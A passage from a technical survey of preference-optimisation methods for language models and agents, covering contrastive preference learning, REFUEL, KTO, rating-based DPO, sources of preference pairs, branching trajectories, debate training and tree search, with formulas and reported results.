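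and the loss is the negative logarithm of this expression with the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$. No values of later states appear, so nothing has to telescope. The environment can be random, and the two segments can even start in different states. Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences of this kind lead to the optimal policy. They also show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is one action long and both start in the same state.

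Adding a reference policy and setting $\gamma$ to 1 turns this loss into M-DPO. The two methods therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about what the labels mean. The formula is exact in both deterministic and random environments if the labels rank decisions, but only in deterministic ones if they rank outcomes. Someone who judged the gamble by regret would favour the safe action even after seeing the gamble succeed.

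Like the DPO loss, this loss does not stop a policy from favouring actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's total by a number $\lambda$ below 1, which gives a lower loss to policies that keep the recorded actions likely.

The researchers tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer and picking objects from a bin. The data consisted of 64-step segments from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward function from the preferences and then applies offline reinforcement learning. With one comparison per segment and direct readings of the robot's state, contrastive preference learning did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images as input, it performed about as well as P-IQL on most tasks,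 but trained 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter of the parameters. PPO did not consistently do better than contrastive preference learning despite 3.84 million additional steps of online experience, although the researchers found PPO hard to tune.

The policy learned entirely from stored data, but its labels came from a trained agent rather than a person watching stored clips. Hejna and colleagues used this agent, which they had trained to 100% success partly on online data, to compute regret. The experiments therefore show that a supervised loss can make good use of accurate regret labels, but not that a developer can obtain them without online reinforcement learning.

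Their smaller test, which used 100 or 500 human judgements on each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, gave mixed results. Contrastive preference learning scored 109 on one hopping dataset, compared with 89 for the best competing method. On one walking dataset it scored only 48, compared with 77 for the best competitor. The researchers suggest that the labeller for the walking data followed fixed rules that did not match regret.

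Later work has addressed the mismatch by changing either the algorithm or how labellers judge. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) keeps the regret model but also labels each trajectory with the policy that produced it, because in a fixed dataset it is hard to tell whether a bad result came from a poor policy or from chance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead examines ways to get labellers to judge by whichever model the algorithm assumes, whether total reward, regret or the change in expected reward.

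### Regressing on differences in future reward: REFUEL

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, designed REFUEL for conversations, where the user's replies are random. The current model first talks with a user up to a randomly chosen turn. From that point it writes two different responses, $y$ and $y'$, and continues both versions of the conversation to the end. A reward model scores each complete conversation, giving $R$ and $R'$. The update then minimises

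$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid s)}-(R-R')\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the conversations. The two responses start from the same state, so the normalising constant cancels, and the loss covers only the turn at which the conversations diverge. The form resembles IPO's squared error, but the target is a measured difference in reward instead of a constant.

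This difference accounts for luck correctly on average. In the gamble, $R-R'$ is 0.3 in 60% of pairs and −0.7 in the other 40%, which averages −0.1. A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, so the update moves towards the safe action. The method needs numerical scores, because a label that gives only the winner would reintroduce the original bias. It also needs a network flexible enough to fit the differences and an environment that can restart from the middle of an attempt. A text conversation can be restarted by feeding in the transcript so far.

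In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. They also tested several variants of DPO and of REBEL, a single-turn method from which REFUEL takes its squared-error loss. The table gives the percentage of 500 test conversations in which GPT-4 preferred each model to the original Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of all five |
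|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn only, stored answers | 51.2 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO, all turns, stored histories | 57.4 | 51.6 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL, all turns, stored histories | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, two rounds | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, for comparison | 70.4 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training DPO on only the last turn of stored conversations, a common way to apply it to dialogue, made the model slightly worse. REFUEL was the only one of these trained models that did better at the end of a conversation than at the start. At the fifth turn, it led the version of DPO that also trained on all turns by 9.4 points. REBEL with stored histories closed more than half of that gap, so the squared-error loss seems to matter as well as the fresh histories. Each win rate has a sampling error of about 2 points, so REFUEL's leads of 4.0 points over REBEL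 and 3.2 over the 70-billion-parameter model are less certain than its lead over DPO.

Unlike DMPO and contrastive preference learning, REFUEL is designed to use new interaction, and its guarantees assume that each round's data come from the latest policy. In this experiment, however, the first round already reached an average of 56.3%. That round was offline in the sense that its dataset was fixed during training, because the starting model generated all its conversations before any update. It still required a real or simulated user to reply to both versions of every conversation.

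## Which existing outputs can serve as training data

The DPO loss needs only two outputs for the same prompt, a label marking the better one, and the probability of each output under the policy and the reference policy. The outputs can therefore come from human writers, another company's model or an older checkpoint.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO are more restricted in which outputs they can use, because their updates estimate an average over the current policy's own outputs. If an output came from an older policy, its contribution must be multiplied by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ to keep the estimate unbiased. This weight can grow quickly. If each of 100 tokens has become 5% more likely, the whole output gets a weight of about 130. For text by a person or a closed model, the developer can't calculate the weight because they don't know the denominator.

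In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how stale samples affected learning when they used PPO to reward a language model for short answers. The model generated up to 256 answers per round, but each update used only 64, so later updates in a round used answers from an outdated policy. Larger rounds slowed learning. Reusing the same samples for up to eight updates did little harm, which the researchers attribute to PPO's clipping.

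Policy-gradient losses can still work on stored data. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied PPO's clipped loss to a fixed dataset, with a reward of 1 for every chosen output and −1 for every rejected one. The method matched DPO on all their models except the largest, a 30-billion-parameter Llama, but was sensitive to its settings.

The source of the outputs still affects what the model learns from DPO. Training starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so a mistake the model often makes gets the same initial weight as one it would never make.

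### Outputs from the model being trained

In the original recipe, the reference policy generates both outputs. The pairs therefore compare outputs that the model is likely to produce, and the rejected ones are mistakes it is likely to repeat. Because both outputs come from the same model, they usually differ little in style. But similar outputs can cause likelihood displacement, as in the experiment where training on pairs of refusals made a model refuse less. The pairs also cannot include any behaviour that the model never sampled.

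Tajwar and colleagues compared stored and fresh pairs on three tasks with rewards based on length. The first rewarded very short answers, which the reference policy rarely wrote. The second rewarded answers close to the dataset's average length. The third also rewarded short answers, but the researchers had cut most of the stored answers short, so the data no longer resembled the reference policy's output. On the first and third tasks, a version of DPO that kept drawing new pairs learned faster and ended with a better policy than offline DPO. On the second task, all methods performed about equally well.

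This suggests that stored pairs are enough when the best outputs are already likely under the reference policy. Length is an unusually simple reward, but fresh pairs also did better in Swamy and colleagues' experiment with Reddit summaries, described earlier.

Outputs from other models can also have an advantage. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on pairs from a single model, both the chosen and the rejected outputs became less likely. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen outputs became more likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's answers differ more in meaning because they come from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Mistral-7B is also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

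Outputs from earlier checkpoints fall between these cases. They resemble what the model writes now, but may contain mistakes it no longer makes, and DPO will still spend updates on those mistakes.

### Stored attempts with a checker's verdict

Failed attempts are of little use for supervised fine-tuning, but DPO can use them as rejected outputs. Suppose a developer has stored eight attempts at each problem and a program has checked the answers. If three attempts pass, each can be paired with any of the five failures, which gives 15 pairs. With $k$ passing attempts there are $k(8-k)$ pairs, so a problem where all eight attempts pass or all eight fail gives none.

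| Pass rate | Problems with no pair | Average pairs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 17% | 9.0 |
| 50% | 1% | 14.0 |
| 80% | 17% | 9.0 |
| 95% | 66% | 2.7 |

The table assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to pass. At a 5% pass rate, about 66% of problems have no passing attempt among the eight, so the hardest problems are mostly missing from the dataset, much as they are from GRPO's updates. The 15 pairs in the example contain less information than 15 independent pairs would, because they reuse the same eight outputs. Unless developers limit the number of pairs per problem, they give the most weight to problems that the model solves about half the time.

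Correctness may also matter less than the labels imply. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested DPO on four sets of answer pairs, with all answers written by Nemotron-4B for the same 3,500 mathematics problems. The sets covered every combination of correct and incorrect answers, including a wrong answer marked as chosen over a correct one. Each set improved Nemotron-8B, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correctness cannot account for all of these gains, so a higher score after DPO does not prove that the model learned the intended preference.

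A developer can also split long attempts into steps and compare the steps. If every attempt fails, a stronger model may be able to supply a correct one. The two outputs then come from different models, and the label always favours the stronger model's output.

### Pairs written by other models

Zhao and colleagues note that outputs from outside can show a model behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably. They also carry their author's habits. Suppose a strong model uses headings in 80% of its answers and a weak one in 20%. If the strong model writes every chosen answer and the weak one every rejected answer, a classifier that sees only the headings can pick the chosen answer 80% of the time, guessing when both or neither have them. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give the general formula for any such feature:

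$$\mathrm{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rates at which the two models use the feature, and the formula assumes that their outputs are independent. More pairs from the same two models would not reduce the bias. If a judge instead preferred each model's answer half the time, regardless of headings, the feature would not predict which answer was preferred.

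The paper is a reply to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two outputs even if neither is better than what it already writes. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had finished supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, they took the chosen answer from a small model and the rejected answer from an even smaller one in the same family, without using a judge. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

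| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, several strong models judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs worked as well as training on a dataset whose GPT-4o labels alone cost about $10,000. The weak pairs were labelled by a rule that the larger model's answer is better, and GPT-4o agreed with this rule for 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. Relabelling those pairs with GPT-4o gave a similar final score of 62.9.

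A smaller test shows how a model can go beyond its examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the preferred answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. The model learned to use more headings, but nothing in the pairs set an upper limit. This helps explain how weak pairs can improve a stronger model, and why a small, accidental difference in style can grow into a large one.

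Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Training moves the student's parameters in the direction from the weaker teacher's parameters to the stronger teacher's. The stronger teacher's parameters are closer in direction to the correct ones, so this movement is partly towards the correct parameters, even if both teachers are poor. The rest of the movement is error, which does little harm in high dimensions because it rarely coincides with the student's own errors.

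The hypothesis has limits. Across 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, results improved as the quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training Tülu on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model paired with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. In those runs, Tülu became less likely to produce either the preferred or the rejected answers, and the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing rejected answers that were better than Tülu's own.

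Curci and colleagues got much worse results with pairs from two models. They started with a preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B, in which many models had written the answers and a judge had ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, from 38.75%, while the two-model datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also learned less from Qwen3-4B paired with Qwen3-0.6B than from the original data.

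A proposed explanation is that the policy learned to recognise which model wrote each answer. In the single-pair runs, it ranked the training pairs correctly far more often, but its benchmark scores improved less. The larger Qwen model's answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% for chosen answers in the original dataset. Length can't be the whole cause, because the OLMo pairs had almost no length gap and also gave poor results. On grade-school mathematics, a classifier that saw only formatting partly separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones for one OLMo pair, and did so perfectly for another.

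The researchers did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. They did test a dataset of answers from nine models, using benchmark scores instead of a judge to decide which model's answer to prefer. Gemma-2-2B's average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, and two of the other three models also improved, but the gains were still well below those from the judged data.

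The two papers report conflicting results even for closely related models. Geng and colleagues raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0 with a single pair of Qwen models, against 54.8 with the judged OLMo 2 data. Curci and colleagues trained different models and did not test that Qwen pair. One of their pairs that did badly, Gemma-2-27B over Gemma-2-9B, came from two models much stronger than the 1-billion-parameter student, much like the Qwen pairings that had harmed Tülu. That gap in strength may explain the result, but it is a weaker explanation for Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B, which also did badly. A single pair of models is therefore an inexpensive option to test, but not a proven replacement for varied, judged data.

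*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, supports part of each position. Using stronger models to write the answers did not help by itself, but widening the contrast between chosen and rejected answers did. Curci and colleagues add that the Olmo developers found model-size pairs and judge-labelled pairs complementary. The DPO stage raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 66.2% to 70.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8% to 81.9% on a coding benchmark, but lowered it from 83.9% to 80.6% on a test of precise instruction-following. These changes combine the effects of the data, labels and loss, so they do not show which source of outputs caused them.

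### Human text and fine-tuning on the chosen outputs

Human-written answers usually serve as the chosen outputs, with a model's attempts as the rejected ones. These answers can demonstrate skills that the model lacks, but the label again matches who wrote the answer, so the policy may learn the surface features of human writing instead. Comparisons between several human answers avoid that problem, but the people judging them disagree. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that most public preference datasets combine judgements from many people who probably contradict one another. Liu and colleagues warn that treating these judgements as a single preference favours the majority's view.

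The usual remedy for unfamiliar outputs is to fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen outputs before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tests this on a model that answers questions about images, using preference pairs collected for another family of models. Plain DPO converged slowly and had unstable gradients, while fine-tuning first gave steadier updates. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models trained with DPO but without supervised fine-tuning tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

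Fine-tuning on the chosen outputs before DPO can make the model worse when those outputs are weak. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to keep only answers from models weaker than Llama 3. SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO directly on the pairs raised it to 64.5. Fine-tuning first therefore makes sense only if the chosen outputs are worth imitating, not merely better than the rejected ones.

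Even with good outputs, fine-tuning can make likelihood displacement more likely. Let $p_c$ be the distribution of chosen outputs, and suppose fine-tuning has made the reference policy match it exactly. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_c}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_c\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

When the reference policy already fits the chosen outputs as well as possible, any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. Tajwar and colleagues point out that ordinary training pipelines don't meet this condition exactly, but they still saw the chosen outputs become less likely in many of their own runs.

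### Single outputs marked good or bad: KTO

A deployed chatbot's logs usually contain one answer per prompt, perhaps with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. To use such an answer, DPO needs a second one to compare it with, but KTO, the single-output loss behind M-KTO, does not. KTO is based on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

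In the notation used for DPO, the KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad
v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\beta z_0\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta z_0-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for desirable outputs and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. Training raises the implicit reward of desirable outputs above the reference point $\beta z_0$ and lowers that of undesirable outputs below it. In principle, $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. If the policy makes all kinds of output more likely, the reference point rises too, which limits the benefit of such a change.

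Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require new samples, so Ethayarajh and colleagues use a rough estimate. Within each small batch, they match every prompt with an output written for a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. They do not backpropagate through this estimate.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable outputs, $n_D$ and $n_U$. The KTO paper recommends keeping $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. With three passing attempts, five failures and $\lambda_U$ set to 1, $\lambda_D$ should be between about 1.7 and 2.5. Unlike DPO, KTO can also learn from a problem on which all eight attempts failed, though only what to avoid.

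KTO gives very surprising labels little weight, whereas DPO weights them heavily. If a pair's margin is −5, DPO gives it a weight of 0.99. If a desirable output's implicit reward is 5 below KTO's reference point, KTO gives it a weight of less than 0.01, ignoring $\lambda_D$. This protects the policy from mislabelled outputs, but KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend DPO for pairs with little noise or contradiction, and KTO for noisier pairs and for single labels.

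In their experiments, KTO often did better than DPO even on paired data. On UltraFeedback, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 40.0% of grade-school mathematics problems after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. It still solved 50.0% when KTO used only one output from each pair. On Llama-7B, KTO outperformed DPO even after the researchers had discarded up to 90% of the desirable outputs. On another dataset, again with one output per prompt, KTO won 63% of comparisons with reference answers and DPO 60%, with margins of error of nearly 4 points. KTO's multi-turn version was no better than DPO's on the mathematics tasks described earlier, so the 13.5-point lead is not a reliable guide to other tasks.

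User logs that label each output separately can also mislead training, because users may reject reasonable answers to hard questions more often than mediocre answers to easy ones. A model trained with KTO on these labels can then learn to avoid answers that were as good as it could give. Preference pairs avoid this problem because both outputs answer the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels out.

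### Ratings, rankings and an unlabelled third output

Some datasets record a score for each output. A developer can turn scores into pairs by choosing the higher one, or into KTO labels by setting a threshold and giving more weight to extreme scores. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, instead put the difference in scores into the loss. Their first method, RDPO, adds the rating to the reward before the DPO derivation begins, which gives

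$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}(s_c-s_r)\Big)\Big]$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the two ratings, and a smaller $\beta_1$ expresses more trust in them. If $\beta/\beta_1$ is 0.2, outputs rated 5 and 1 need an implicit reward gap of 0.8 to reach the same loss as outputs rated 4 and 3 with a gap of 0.2. Clear preferences therefore move the policy further than narrow ones.

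The second method, ML-RDPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a squared-error term that penalises the difference between the implicit reward gap and the rating gap. Because the two terms are separate, the ratings and the preferences can come from different prompts.

Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, because known guarantees for methods that use only preferences worsen exponentially as the range of rewards grows. The advantage shrinks as ratings become less accurate, but persists with some noise. In tests with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate, followed by ML-RDPO.

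A preference between two outputs doesn't show whether either is good, and the gap between their ratings solves only part of this problem. Outputs rated 5 and 4 have the same gap as outputs rated 2 and 1, although a developer might want the model to imitate both outputs in the first pair and neither in the second. KTO with a threshold of 3 would make that distinction.

For rankings of several outputs, Liu and colleagues describe an alternative to splitting them into pairs. Preference ranking optimisation treats a ranking as a series of choices. The best output has to beat all the others, then the second-best has to beat those that remain. Leaving out a scaling factor based on reward differences, the loss for $N$ outputs is

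$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\log\frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{N}e^{q_j}}$$

where $q_i$ is the average log-probability per token of the output ranked $i$. For four outputs, this gives three terms instead of six pairs, and each term compares an output with every worse one at once.

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a third output that nobody has labelled. Before training, the reference policy writes one answer to each prompt by always choosing its most likely next token, and the developer stores it. This reference-greedy answer, $y_g$, represents what the model would probably have written without further training. The new loss penalises it whenever the policy still gives the rejected output a higher probability than the chosen one:

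$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\max\Big(0,\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}\Big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}(y_g)$$

The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}$ grows with the average log-probability of $y_g$, and no gradient passes through the factor in front of it. Sun calls the method DPOP, which is also the abbreviation for the unrelated DPO-Positive.

On AlpacaEval 2, DPOP raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 46.4%, compared with 41.8% for DPO and 44.0% for SimPO. On Gemma-2-9B, DPOP reached 78.2%, compared with 74.9% for the best alternative. Sun also used this benchmark to compare settings, so part of DPOP's lead may come from picking the best one. The fifth-best setting on Llama scored 43.5%, slightly below SimPO.

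The condition that activates the penalty also depends on length, because it compares total log-probabilities. In the earlier example of a 200-token chosen answer and a 100-token rejected one, the totals were −100 and −60. The penalty would apply with a factor of 40, even though the chosen answer was already more likely per token. The stored answer may also be a good one, since no person, judge or checker has assessed it. Sun leaves open how to tell which reference-greedy answers to penalise and which to keep.

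## Turning trajectories into preference pairs

When each attempt is a single answer, a developer simply compares two answers. When an attempt has many turns, the developer can compare two whole attempts, two actions taken in the same state, or something in between. This choice affects credit assignment, the reinforcement learning term for the problem of determining which actions to encourage or discourage. It also determines how many times the agent must run before training.

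### Whole attempts

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, compare whole attempts in a loop called exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). They first fine-tune a model on expert trajectories. The resulting agent attempts every training task once, and the environment returns a final reward between 0 and 1 for each attempt. They pair each attempt with the expert's trajectory for the same task, mark the one with the higher reward as chosen and discard ties. After DPO training on these pairs, the improved agent can collect new failures for the next round.

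The table shows average rewards, multiplied by 100, for Llama-2-7B-Chat in the same three environments as the DMPO experiments. The method in the middle row adds the agent's own successful attempts to the expert demonstrations and uses no failures.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert trajectories | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
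| SFT with the agent's successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO performed best on every test, so the failures were useful even with such coarse labels. Collecting them took only about 10,200 attempts in total, over two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld, in addition to the expert trajectories.

To see how coarse the labels are, suppose an agent has ten steps to change a customer's flight. In a failed attempt, it spends steps 1 to 5 finding the booking, reading the fare rules and finding a new seat. It then cancels the wrong leg in step 6 and never recovers. A developer pairs this attempt with a successful one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the coefficient $C$ in the first update is +0.05 for every token the agent wrote in the successful attempt and −0.05 for every token it wrote in the failed one. Training therefore discourages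 reading the fare rules as strongly as cancelling the wrong leg.

If both attempts open with exactly the same action, the gradient terms that raise and lower its probability cancel. Later actions follow different histories, so any cancellation depends on how the network generalises between similar states.

Averaging over many pairs also helps. Suppose an attempt has ten steps, each step independently goes wrong 10% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. About 35% of attempts succeed, and the average failed attempt still contains 8.5 sound steps. A sound first step appears in every successful attempt and in 85% of failed ones. If the same policy produced both sides of each pair, 100 pairs would push that step's probability up 100 times and down about 85 times, so the net push is in the right direction but most of the signal cancels out.

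ETO benefits less from this averaging because its chosen trajectories usually come from the expert. Sound actions that the agent words differently from the expert therefore appear mostly in rejected trajectories.

### Two decisions from one saved state

A developer can avoid this by keeping everything before a decision the same and varying only the decision. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Davinci-Tool* with simulated services, such as order management and reminders, whose state a program can save and restore. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on 30,395 demonstrations that had passed automatic checks.

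The fine-tuned model then ran each selected scenario once, always choosing its most likely next token, while the program saved the environment's state before each decision. At up to ten of these decisions, the program restored the saved state and the model sampled two alternative actions. After each alternative, the model again chose its most likely tokens until the task ended. A verifier checked each finished branch against the scenario's requirements.

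The researchers kept a pair only if one candidate action led to success and the other to failure, and they kept at most one pair per decision point. They computed the DPO loss only on the turn where the branches diverge, and used the rest of each branch only to determine the label. The chosen and rejected turns average about 70 tokens each, in contexts that average 3,340 tokens.

In the flight example, restoring the state before step 6 and cancelling the right leg would lead to success, so the pair would contrast the two cancellations. A fork at step 8 would produce no pair if every branch failed. Steps 1 to 5 are mostly protected from being penalised, because replacing one sound action with another usually doesn't change the outcome.

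The protection is incomplete because each branch has only one continuation. For example, a slightly different query about the fare rules in step 2 might happen to lead the model to cancel the right leg four steps later. The original query would then become the rejected action, although it was just as good. The label also depends on what this model does next, so a better plan that the model cannot carry out is labelled the worse decision.

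Training on 1,150 such pairs raised the model's score from 85.1 to 88.2 on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, and from 60.6 to 62.8 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling test. On MCP-Atlas, which covers a wide range of tools, the score rose from 52.8 to 56.2, a gain of three tasks out of 89. Fine-tuning on demonstrations had already produced over 90% of the total improvement on each test. Yuan and colleagues' main results include no model trained on whole-attempt pairs from the same scenarios, so those results do not show how much the finer labels contributed.

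Each scenario has at most 21 completed runs, made up of the original run and two branches at each of ten decision points. Each decision point gives at most one pair, so 1,150 pairs require at least 115 scenarios and about 2,400 runs under this schedule. More were needed if some decision points gave no pair.

### Branching debates

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) branched at every turn and also recorded how much better one branch was than the other. Debate is a proposed method for supervising models that know more than their supervisor. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides between them. In this study, the questions were about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debate had two turns, and the debaters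 could respond only to speeches from earlier turns.

For each debate, the researchers picked one side to train on and sampled two speeches from it whenever its turn came. Two opening speeches, each followed by two possible second speeches, gave four transcripts. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human judgements, then scored each transcript by its confidence in that side. Each second speech received its transcript's score, and each opening speech received the average score of the two transcripts that contained it. This produced three preference pairs, one of opening speeches and two of second speeches.

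Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the transcripts that begin with speech A, and 0.5 and 0.3 in those that begin with speech B. Speech A scores 0.7 and speech B scores 0.4. Ordinary DPO would record only that A won. Arnesen and colleagues instead convert the two scores, $C_A$ and $C_B$, into a target probability $q$:

$$q=\sigma\big(\gamma(C_A-C_B)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

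Here $m$ is the implicit reward of A minus that of B, and $\gamma$ is 7. Training also adds a small SFT term for the better speech. In the example, $q$ is 0.89, and the loss is lowest when $m$ is 2.1. If the scores had differed by only 0.02, $q$ would be 0.53 and the best margin 0.14. The best margin is therefore finite, as in IPO, but here it grows with the difference in scores.

This reduces but does not remove the error in the earlier example, where the gamble wins most comparisons but has the lower average payoff. If those payoffs replaced the judge's confidence, the average target for the gamble would be 54%, compared with 60% under ordinary labels. The target would have to be below 50% to produce the correct ranking.

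Keeping the size of the difference clearly helped in the debates themselves. The researchers trained models with three ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. Two of these models beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 71% and 67% of debates. Both lost narrowly to the third, whose reward used the confidence directly.

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B in two rounds. Each round added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, which required about 10,000 judged transcripts. Training raised the model's win rate against other checkpoints from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on debates between two copies of the model rose by 4 percentage points, although training rewarded only persuasion and never used the correct answers.

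Debate was compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues without an opponent for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Training made the consultants more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

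Most of the gap seems to come from the judge reading both sides. Accuracy was 75% when the judge read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can train useful debaters, but it provides little evidence about how well branching assigns credit across turns.

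### Tree search

Branching in two at every turn soon becomes impractical, since ten turns would produce 1,024 transcripts. Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, used Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates runs on promising branches. Each node of the tree is a web page together with the agent's earlier actions. At a new node, the model proposes several actions and ranks them by how useful they seem. On later passes, the search takes the action with the highest value of

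$$Q(h,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1+N(h')}}$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the estimated chance of success after action $a$ at node $h$, $N(h)$ is the number of visits to that node, $N(h')$ is the number of visits to the node that the action leads to, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, the agent completes the task from there. The final reward, 1 or 0, updates the average for every action on the path.

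Each action's score combines its average reward with its place in the model's ranking. Two actions on the same page form a pair if their scores differ by more than a threshold. An action that led to success in three of four runs would normally be preferred to one that did so in one of four. Using several runs makes the label less sensitive to one lucky run.

Tree-search pairs improved on whole-attempt pairs by much more on the longer of two tasks. On WebShop, where attempts average 6.8 steps, DPO on whole attempts raised the success rate from 28.6% to 40.6% (a chart in the same paper shows 37.5%), and tree-search pairs added only 0.9 points. The other task, booking restaurant tables on the live OpenTable site, takes 13.9 steps on average. DPO on whole attempts reached 71.8% on this task, and tree-search pairs based only on outcomes reached 75.2%. Adding the model's rankings raised this to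 81.7%.

Putta and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the tasks, which is plausible, but the models and measures of success also differed between tasks. On OpenTable, about two-thirds of the improvement over whole-attempt pairs came from the rankings rather than the branching.

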